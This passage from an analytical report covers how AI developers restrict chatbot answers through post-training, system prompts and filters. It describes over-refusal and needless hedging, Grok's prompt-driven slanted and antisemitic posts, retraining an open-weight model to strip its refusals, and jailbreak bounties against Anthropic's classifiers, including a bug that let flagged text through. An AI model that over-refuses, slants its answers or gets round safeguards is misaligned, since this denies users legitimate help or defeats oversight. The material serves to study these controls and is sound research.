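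Ball and Hackemann consider written guidelines easier to change than collections of human preferences, which is plausible because a model can produce new examples overnight. A few employees could also suppress a subject by changing the guidelines, whereas with RLHF the company would have to brief its evaluators, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist.

Evaluators have limited independence. Ouyang and colleagues selected InstructGPT's contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers' judgements, wrote their instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but each comparison usually had only one judge, so many disagreements were not recorded.

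*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a clear selection effect. It cites findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, but notes that the cause is uncertain. Such a slant could come from a deliberate instruction or from the habits of 40 people. Only a deliberate choice would count as censorship under the working definition, and outsiders who see only the answers have little way to tell which it was.

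### What post-training costs

Supervised fine-tuning of the largest version of InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at a quadrillion calculations a second.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an even smaller share for post-training in a Chinese open-weight model. Pretraining took 2,664,000 chip-hours, and teaching the model to handle long texts took another 119,000. Post-training took 5,000, worth about $10,000 at the report's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. These figures exclude earlier research, trial runs and the training of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, which supplied some of the post-training material.

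Post-training's share of the computing used in training has since grown. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, reports that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 chip-hours. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, claims in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it used more computing for post-training than was used to pretrain the base model.

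| Model | Post-training computing, as a share of pretraining | Main purpose of the post-training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 1.8% | Following instructions |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 0.2% | Assistant behaviour and some reasoning |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 5%, reinforcement learning only | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | More than 10% | Reasoning, coding and use of tools |
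| Composer 1.5 (2026) | More than 100% | Coding |

The companies don't all count the same things, so the table is a better guide to the trend than to exact ratios. Research on small models suggests that the growth may continue. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that the optimal share of a fixed computing budget for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. Leading models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, so this is only weak evidence about them.

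Very little of the new spending appears to concern what a model may say. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers trained specialist models in mathematics, programming, logic and three kinds of multi-step task, then used them to produce training data for the final model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for one model and $0.9 million for a smaller one, and measured the benefit with a software engineering test. For the larger model, generating answers took 43.8% of the money, adjusting the weights 43.5% and grading the answers 12.7%.

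None of these developers gives a separate figure for content policy. DeepSeek-V3.2 combined training on human preferences with training on reasoning in a single stage, so even its developers might struggle to separate the cost of each. If DeepSeek-V3's entire final post-training run used about $10,000 of computing, whatever part taught it to avoid certain subjects cost no more than that. Writing the policy, preparing examples and testing the result probably cost more than the computing did.

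### Trained refusals and their side effects

InstructGPT is good evidence that post-training can change a model's general behaviour. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and it made up information about half as often in tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the given text. It produced fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, by about 25%, only when researchers asked for respectful text. When they asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

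This resulted as much from the contractors' instructions as from a weakness in the method. During training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, and a model trained to be helpful in this way writes insults when asked. OpenAI left refusal training for later work.

InstructGPT also learned to hedge unnecessarily. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came from their instruction to reward humility about uncertain matters, which the reward model then applied too widely. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that evaluators choosing text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive or insubstantial answers. A company that asks evaluators to avoid controversy could therefore produce a model that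 deflects questions about well-established facts.

Over-refusal is the more familiar side effect. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2024) tested 32 models on harmless requests that sound harmful and on toxic ones. Models that rejected more of the toxic requests tended to reject more of the harmless ones too. This is a correlation across models from different companies, so it doesn't prove that a particular developer must reject more harmless requests to reject more toxic ones. But it suggests that many developers had made their models more cautious without making them much better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

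In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the precision of trained refusals depended on how they had filtered the pretraining data. The distinctions a model can make before refusal training evidently limit how precise its refusals can be. Political subjects may be difficult because a model trained not to discuss one protest must still answer questions about other protests, which use nearly the same words.

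### How deep the refusals go

Ball and Hackemann describe the changes made in post-training as persistent but shallower than those made in pretraining. One reason is that, under the formula for RLHF, the new model is a reweighted version of the old one. Another is that safety training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer in the models that Qi and colleagues examined in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). These models had learned to begin with a refusal, and the rest of the answer followed from that opening. When the researchers trained models to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, the refusals became harder to bypass, so the shallowness depends at least partly on how developers train the models.

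Later training can undo post-training safeguards even when nobody intends it to, as O'Brien and colleagues showed in a test with Wikipedia text. Businesses that adapt an open-weight model to their own purposes may therefore remove some of its restrictions by accident.

Users of a hosted model cannot retrain it, but they control much of the text it reads. Millière (2023) argues in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that this makes trained restrictions inherently fragile. If a user gives a large base model a few English sentences with their French translations, then one without, the model will translate the last one, although nobody trained it specifically to translate and its weights have not changed. This flexibility makes models useful, but Millière argues that it also lets a user's text override trained refusals, and that developers cannot fully prevent this without severely damaging the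 model's abilities.

As Millière predicted, the problem has lasted. Attempts to bypass safeguards still succeed relatively often, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. However, success rates have fallen while models have become far more capable, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem with less loss of capability than he feared. Filters around the models may account for some of this decline, in which case the refusals themselves have improved less than the overall success rates suggest.

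### Retraining away another company's refusals

When a developer releases a model's weights, others can use post-training to reverse the developer's choices. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did this with DeepSeek-R1, which gave the Chinese government's position on subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre or avoided the question. In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version with open weights.

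The project was small compared with developing a model. Perplexity reported that experts identified about 300 subjects censored in China, and that its training set contained about 40,000 questions in several languages. It tested the model on more than 1,000 questions, with human annotators and language models judging the answers. By its account, R1 1776 answered questions the original model had evaded, and did about as well as before on mathematics and reasoning.

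The censored facts may have been in DeepSeek's weights all along, but R1 1776 doesn't prove it, because Perplexity's training material included full answers that could have taught the model some of them. A better test would use censored subjects absent from the 40,000 questions. If the retrained model also answered freely on those, it must have been using information that was in the weights before retraining.

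Perplexity's evaluation of its own product also needs outside confirmation. Rager and colleagues, in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), searched for subjects that a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, would refuse to discuss. The standard version remained largely uncensored, but a compressed copy, which stored the weights less precisely to save memory, again gave refusals consistent with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. One explanation is that the retraining had overridden the old behaviour without removing it, and that the small errors introduced by compression were enough to restore it. If so, uncensoring a model by post-training is shallow in the same way as censoring it.

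R1 1776 isn't a neutral version of DeepSeek-R1 either, because one company, Perplexity, decided which subjects counted as censored and what a good answer to them looked like. Its choices were public enough for others to examine the result.

### Unlearning

Refusal training is meant to keep a model from expressing knowledge it has, while unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge after pretraining. The aim is to get the benefits of data filtering without training a new model. A typical method trains the model on text about the unwanted subject to worsen its predictions or disrupt the internal signals the text produces, and on other text to keep its performance there steady.

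Current methods can sharply lower scores on the targeted subject, but the knowledge is often easy to restore. Rathi and Radford's largest models needed less text to recover it after unlearning than after data filtering. A model that had lost the knowledge should need about as much text to relearn it as one that had never had it, so this suggests that much of the knowledge remained in some form.

Post-training methods that disrupt a model's internal signals have one advantage over filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' tests showed that these methods can stop a model from using information supplied in the conversation. This would help a censor keep the model from using forbidden information it finds through web search. It could also make the model worse at summarising any document that touches on the forbidden subject, and users would probably notice.

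### Post-training on the five measures

Post-training costs far less than repeating pretraining, at least for changes in what a model may say. Ball and Hackemann rate its computing needs as moderate to high, but that rating fits a full post-training run for a leading model better than a policy change on one subject. Refusals don't add to the cost of running the model and may even save computing, because they tend to be short. The main ongoing drawback is that over-refusal deprives users of useful answers.

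Post-training works well for direct questions but unevenly elsewhere. A trained model can handle unfamiliar wordings that a keyword list would miss, and it can slant its answers or change the subject as readily as it can openly refuse. This makes post-training the most versatile of the methods so far. It is also imprecise, because the developer specifies examples or principles and cannot fully predict how the model will extend them. Both efficacy rates depend on the subject and on how carefully the developer chose the examples near the boundary.

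A change of policy takes days or weeks to reach users. That is less time than pretraining takes, but the news can change faster. The post-training of *Olmo 3* (2025), whose developers documented its training in unusual detail, took about nine days, including supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The developers ran each stage several times with different settings because they could not reliably predict which would work best. For a later version, reinforcement learning alone took four weeks on 200 chips. A company that wants to change only one policy can train the existing model further in a much shorter run, but it still has to check that nothing else has changed.

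Open refusals are more transparent than slanted answers. A user who gets an open refusal can tell that some control exists, though not who ordered it or how far it extends. Users may not notice a slanted answer at all. Outsiders rarely see the evaluators' instructions or the training examples, even in countries such as China, where the authorities require developers to prepare questions that a model must refuse. When a developer releases the weights of both the base model and the post-trained version, as DeepSeek did with V3, researchers can ask both the same questions, with suitable prompts for the base model, and attribute consistent differences to post-training.

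Circumvention on a hosted model takes little equipment, since the user can only change the text and try again, but it has been requiring more skill and patience. Retraining an open-weight model can remove refusals more thoroughly. For a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, this requires expensive hardware and technical staff, which most individuals don't have. But only one group has to do the work. Once Perplexity had published R1 1776, anyone with a suitable computer could download it, and others could use it through companies that hosted it.

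## Instructions added at run time

A provider can also change a chatbot's answers without changing its weights, by editing the system prompt that precedes the user's message. The prompt can set the chatbot's name and tone, give the date, list the tools it can use, or forbid a subject. Chat app users normally don't see the prompt.

### How a system prompt works

The model reads the system prompt and the conversation as one sequence of tokens. It therefore computes

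P(answer | system prompt, question)

instead of P(answer | question). The same question can draw a refusal almost every time after one prompt and almost never after another.

Hidden markers show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. A base model would treat both as text to continue, so developers teach the difference in post-training. They train the model to follow the system prompt in conversations where the two conflict, such as when the system prompt limits the assistant to cooking and the user asks for tax advice. They also include requests that fit the prompt, to keep the model from learning to refuse everything the prompt doesn't mention. The priority given to the system prompt is a learned tendency, like a trained refusal, and the software doesn't enforce it.

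More than one company may add instructions. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's published order of priority, in which OpenAI's own instructions come first, then those of the business that builds on its model, then the user's. Each party normally sees only what it wrote. A business whose customers complain about a refusal may therefore not know whether its own instructions or its supplier's caused it.

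Long lists of instructions are harder for a model to follow. Neumann and colleagues cite earlier research in which models struggled with complex constraints, particularly in long conversations. A model that followed each of ten rules 98% of the time, independently, would follow all ten in only about 82% of its answers (0.98¹⁰). One remedy is to supply a rule only when it is relevant to the conversation, as OpenAI did before the 2024 US election.

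### The instruction on voting

In January 2024, around the time OpenAI announced its referrals to CanIVote.org, the blogger dmicz got ChatGPT to output instructions on voting questions. The instructions include the refusal line that Wang and Göksel quote, but show that the line reached the model in two steps.

The system prompt contained only a description of a tool and an instruction to use it whenever someone asked about voting procedures in the United States. The tool then returned the policy, which required ChatGPT to refuse general questions about ballots, registration, early voting, postal voting and polling places in the US, and direct the user to CanIVote.org. ChatGPT could answer the same questions about other countries, and questions about candidates or particular ballot measures. If the user hadn't named a country, it had to ask. OpenAI also ordered the model never to explain the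 policy or mention the tool.

OpenAI has not confirmed this wording in its election posts. But dmicz points out that text a model makes up tends to vary between attempts, while several people had extracted matching prompts from ChatGPT by different means. That is a good reason to think the text was genuine, though not that it was complete.

The tool description was about 80 words long and the policy about 150, or roughly 300 tokens together. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens read, including both texts in a billion conversations would cost a provider $300,000. Including the description in all of them, but the policy only in the 1% that concern voting, would cost about $102,000. Even that is ten times the computing cost of DeepSeek-V3's final post-training run. A system prompt is cheap mainly because nobody has to collect examples, retrain the model and test the result.

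In this arrangement the model itself had to recognise the subject, although some products use a separate classifier to trigger extra instructions. OpenAI has not reported how many voting questions ChatGPT missed or how many permitted questions it refused. Ten days after the announcement, a tester asked GPT-4 about wearing a MAGA hat to vote in Texas. It replied that this was legal, although Texas is one of 21 states that ban campaign clothing at polling places, according to AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024). ChatGPT's instructions applied only if the tester used the app rather than the API, in which case the instructions failed on a question they arguably covered.

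OpenAI extended its referrals during the year. In May, it began referring people who asked about voting in the European Parliament election to the parliament's website. Starting on US election day, it encouraged people who asked for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press. About 2 million responses over two days included this advice. OpenAI did not disclose whether it used the same tool for these referrals.

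Anthropic took a less restrictive approach to election questions. It added the model's training cutoff date to Claude's system prompt, which means the model can answer while warning the user that its information is old. It also showed people who asked for voting information a pop-up link to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service.

### Grok in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, many times in 2025. Grok replies publicly to users of the social network X, so odd answers soon attracted attention. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025) describes several of the incidents.

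In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and saw in its displayed reasoning an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading it. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, replied that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, and that xAI had reversed it once users pointed it out. He added that Musk was not involved.

On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. According to an xAI statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. that day to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company issued the statement the next day but didn't disclose the wording or name the person. A likely reason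 for the irrelevant replies is that the model read the instruction before every question. OpenAI's two-step arrangement reduces this risk.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it described right-wing violence as deadlier than left-wing violence. By 7 July xAI had instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI had also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that it could substantiate. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, recommended Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took it offline.

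Many reporters linked these posts to the new line about political incorrectness. The company gave a different explanation in a statement from Grok's account, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes. It said its engineers had run ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed, and had traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. An update had accidentally restored these old instructions. They were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

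If xAI's explanation is right, two of the three lines were not about politics. An instruction to match the tone of a thread is harmless in most threads, but in a hateful one it led Grok to join in. xAI acknowledged that the lines had steered Grok away from its "core values" in some circumstances. A system prompt can evidently loosen the restrictions a model learned in post-training as well as add new ones.

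xAI also used the prompt to repair behaviour that it apparently hadn't asked for. Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When AFP asked whether humans should colonise Mars, it searched his posts and gave his view as its main answer, as SpaceDaily reported. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

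### How far the prompts moved Grok's politics

The New York Times tested the effect of these changes, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

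By 11 July the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version without these instructions, which xAI sells to businesses, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

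Asking one model the same questions under different prompts is a good way to isolate the prompt's effect. The results suggest that xAI could shift Grok's politics substantially with prompts, but not precisely. An instruction to distrust the media or be politically incorrect doesn't specify a position on abortion, so the model has to infer one from what else it has learned.

Grok's answer on the number of genders changed from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two by 11 July. On 15 July xAI went back to an earlier prompt. In another case, Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk promised to "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to low fertility rates, according to the Florida radio station WUSF (2025). A new prompt is the most likely explanation, because retraining and testing a model overnight would be difficult.

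### Side effects of describing the user

Companies increasingly use system prompts to describe the user, which can change how the chatbot treats political and demographic groups even when the prompt gives no instructions about them. Neumann and colleagues tested this on six models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in 2024. They identified the user as a member of one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Muslims or trade union leaders, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They asked for a 200-word description of each of the groups.

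A classifier scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers calculated

spread = most negative score for any audience − least negative score for any audience

If descriptions of centrists scored 0.6 for a socialist reader and 0.1 for a centrist one, and everyone else's fell in between, the spread would be 0.5. They averaged the spreads over all 50 groups, then subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts:

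| Company | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Google | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) |
| OpenAI | 0.127 (GPT-4o) | −0.003 (GPT-4o mini) |

Every model except GPT-4o mini varied its descriptions more by audience when the system prompt identified the user than when users identified themselves. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as defenders of an unequal status quo when the system prompt said the user was a socialist, and as lacking courage when it said the user was a nationalist. When users stated these identities themselves, Claude gave both much the same neutral description.

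The researchers attribute the difference to where the information appeared, but they also changed the wording. In the system prompt, they told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while in the user's message they only stated the identity. The extra sentence could account for much of the effect. Either way, two sentences that a user of a finished product would not see were enough to turn a neutral description into a partisan one.

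In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and disaster relief. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which without ties is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four transplant cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user stated this instead. The two rankings put five of the six pairs of cases in the same order, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In five of the six models, identifying the user in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given to an unidentified user than the user's own statement did, though the differences were modest.

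Some models, mostly the smaller ones, also mistakenly applied the description of the user to themselves and began answers with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition".

### Published, leaked and missing prompts

In May 2025 xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies that published their system prompts, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Other companies keep theirs private, but users often extract them. One collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, contains prompts attributed to products from OpenAI, Google and xAI, though outsiders cannot verify that they are authentic.

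A published prompt may be incomplete. xAI had just blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a prompt line about offending the politically correct, but Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated that record by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically.

Extracted prompts can also be incomplete. Someone who extracted ChatGPT's prompt in January 2024 without mentioning US voting would have found the tool but not the instruction to refuse. Asking the model isn't reliable either, because a provider can tell it to keep its instructions secret. Neumann and colleagues found such wording in a prompt that Microsoft suggests to business customers. Unless the law requires disclosure, outsiders have to rely on the company's word or on a leak.

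### System prompts on the five measures

System prompts take little work to change. Ball and Hackemann rate the computing that prompts need as negligible, which is fair unless the prompt is long. This ease also removes a safeguard, because one employee can edit a prompt, while retraining a model takes a team. xAI reported that an employee had made such an edit in February 2025 and that it happened again in May.

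Efficacy depends on how precisely the company can describe what it wants. The instruction "Refuse questions about voter registration" is clear enough that a model can apply it to wordings its author never thought of. Instructions about attitude or tone have less predictable results, as xAI discovered. None of the companies or studies discussed here reports both efficacy rates for a system prompt.

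Run-time instructions are highly adaptable because a company can put a new prompt into effect, or withdraw it, within minutes. But the company may skip the testing that a slower method would have allowed time for.

Run-time instructions vary more in transparency than training data or post-training. A hidden prompt may leave no trace except a change in the answers. But a prompt states the company's wishes in ordinary language, so a genuine copy gives outsiders unusually direct evidence of what the company intended. Few people would have believed that xAI had told Grok to overlook criticism of Musk without seeing the instruction.

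Instructions added at run time are easier to circumvent than the methods described so far. The user's words enter the same sequence as the company's, and the model has only learned to favour the company's, so a persistent user without technical skill can sometimes get the forbidden answer. Wang and Göksel observe that controls closer to the user are cheaper but easier to get around. Programmers using the API and people running downloaded weights can usually avoid the chat app's instructions because they write the system prompt themselves.

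## Filters that check questions and answers

A system prompt works only if the model follows it, but a filter is separate software and can block an answer that the model has already begun to give. Filters range from simple word lists, which cost almost nothing to run, to language models, which would add considerably to the cost of a chatbot if run on every message.

### Four kinds of filter

An employee can add a phrase to a keyword list in minutes, and the same text always gets the same result. But keywords are as imprecise here as in filtering training data. A list containing "register to vote" would block "When could women first register to vote?" and miss "How do I get on the electoral roll?" Rule-based filters also fail when a user changes the form of a message but not its meaning, as Wu, Chen and colleagues note in *Legilimens* (2024).

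A trained classifier, like those that developers use on training data, handles unfamiliar wording better. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier infers the policy from what labelled examples have in common, without being given the written text. When the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier. Wu and colleagues found that small classifiers were too easy to fool and large ones needed too much computation, since they process every message again with billions of weights.

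Another design uses work that the chatbot's own model has already done. As a model processes text it produces activations, long lists of intermediate numbers that reflect what the text is about. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

probability that the text is forbidden = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

Probes need very little extra computing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Constitutional Classifiers++* using Google's Gemma models. A probe on the version with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Wu and colleagues' filter reads the activations only at the first and last tokens of an answer, so the computing it needs doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. However,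 a probe works only with the model it was trained on, so the developer has to train a new one for each new model.

The most flexible filters apply whatever written policy they are given. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a policy and a piece of text, reason about whether the text breaks the policy, and give a verdict. Users can change what the models flag by editing the policy. OpenAI suggests that a video game forum could use them to find posts about cheating, and a government could just as easily use them to find criticism of its president.

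This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. Safety Reasoner, a similar tool that OpenAI uses internally, has taken up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. OpenAI has also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models applied several policies to each text at once. The larger model got every label right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The test is strict because one wrong label makes the whole text count as a failure. With five policies, for instance, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time would score only about 47%.

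Companies often combine these designs to save money. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small classifiers on every conversation and sends only the relevant ones to Safety Reasoner, a more expensive filter. The small classifiers have to pass on borderline conversations too, because Safety Reasoner cannot check the ones they leave out.

### From the question to the finished answer

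Suppose a company wanted to stop its chatbot from explaining voter registration. An input filter would check each question before it reached the model. If the filter blocked the question, the user would get a fixed message and the company would save the cost of generating an answer. But a question doesn't always indicate what the answer will contain. Someone who asks what to do before moving to Michigan might get a paragraph on registering to vote.

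If the question passes, the model starts to answer, and most chatbots display the text as the model writes it. A filter that waited for the complete answer would make users wait too. The output filter that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* therefore estimates, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the answer. The developer trains this filter on complete answers with a single label each, so it has to learn which openings tend to lead to harmful endings. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, which keeps one odd word from stopping a harmless answer.

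A slower filter can run in the background. OpenAI sometimes uses Safety Reasoner this way, so that users don't have to wait but the company can still intervene. By the time it does, the user may have read some of the answer, and the chatbot has to remove text from the screen. Ball and Hackemann report that Financial Times journalists saw a Chinese chatbot do this.

A filter's effectiveness depends on the surrounding software as well as the classifier. An outside tester appeared to have defeated Anthropic's filters completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged an answer.

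### Why rare subjects produce false alarms

A larger share of a filter's blocks are mistakes when the forbidden topic is rarer. Suppose a chatbot receives a million questions, of which 1,000 are on a forbidden topic. Its filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. It blocks 950 forbidden questions and 4,995 permitted ones, so only about 16% of its 5,945 blocks are correct.

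In general,

share of blocks that are correct = (r × c) / (r × c + (1 − r) × w)

where r is the share of questions on the forbidden topic, c the share of those that the filter catches, and w the share of permitted questions that it wrongly blocks. When r is very small, even a low w produces more wrong blocks than right ones.

The choice of threshold involves the same trade-off as in data filtering. The rates in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical:

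| Threshold | Forbidden questions stopped | Forbidden questions missed | Permitted questions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.05%) | 800 | 200 | About 500 | 62% |
| Medium (95% and 0.5%) | 950 | 50 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Low (99% and 3%) | 990 | 10 | 29,970 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium blocks about 30 more permitted questions for each additional forbidden one, and this number rises to more than 600 when the threshold goes from medium to low.

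The filter's blocks are also more likely to be correct when a larger share of questions concerns the forbidden topic. If the topic were in the news and made up a tenth of all questions, the medium threshold would stop 95,000 forbidden questions and 4,500 permitted ones, so about 95% of its blocks would be correct.

A company therefore has to decide how many mistakes it will accept. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output filters and chose the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on wrong refusals. For example, the filters could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point in longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench's harmless requests.

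### Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built their filters to keep Anthropic's Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As in Constitutional AI, they began with written rules. Their "constitution" lists both permitted and forbidden subjects. The rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals, but forbid help with buying or purifying restricted substances.

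A language model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers for each category. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating and rephrasing them, had a model invent attempts to get past the filters, and added harmless text collected from contractors. This method needs far less human labelling than training a traditional classifier, and researchers can generate new training examples automatically when the rules change.

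To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats the safeguards on most questions about a subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They knew how the system was built and tried to make it answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions, so the prototype leaked a good deal of information but did not fail completely.

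It was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built filters that needed less computing and covered only chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, these filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Wrong refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of attacks of kinds left out of the filters' training, compared with 14% without the filters.

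The system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused nearly half of all traffic. A different system wrongly refused few requests, but it faced only automated tests.

In one comparison, filters reduced harmful answers much more than refusal training did. On a random sample of prompts from the human testers, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding an input filter reduced it to 2%, and using both input and output filters reduced it to 0.5%. These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the prompts came from people trying to defeat the filters.

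Cunningham and colleagues later found that some harmful answers look harmless to a filter that hasn't seen the question, so they replaced the separate question and answer checks with a single classifier that reads both together. It resisted attack better but cost 50% more.

To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front. It cost about a third as much to run as the main one and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If the main classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the two-stage system costs

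1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.43 units

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. In the final version a probe takes its place. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the cost falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of what it was. The system then averages the scores of the probe and the main classifier, which tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing, relative to the separate filters | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
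|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

An approach counts as a "serious weakness" if it produced fairly detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none of them got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

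The saving in computing is the clearest advance. If the earlier filters added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, the new ones add less than 1%. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the filter running in the background. Because that rate includes correct refusals, the share of permitted queries that the filter blocks by mistake must be about 1 in 2,000 or lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the earlier system. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design themselves, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than their comparison suggests.

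There is only weak evidence that the final system is harder to defeat than the two-classifier version. If both systems had the same rate of weaknesses and each attempt were independent, testers making 198,000 attempts would find one weakness or none about 48% of the time. The two systems were also tested with different questions and protected different models. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

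### How long it takes an expert to get through

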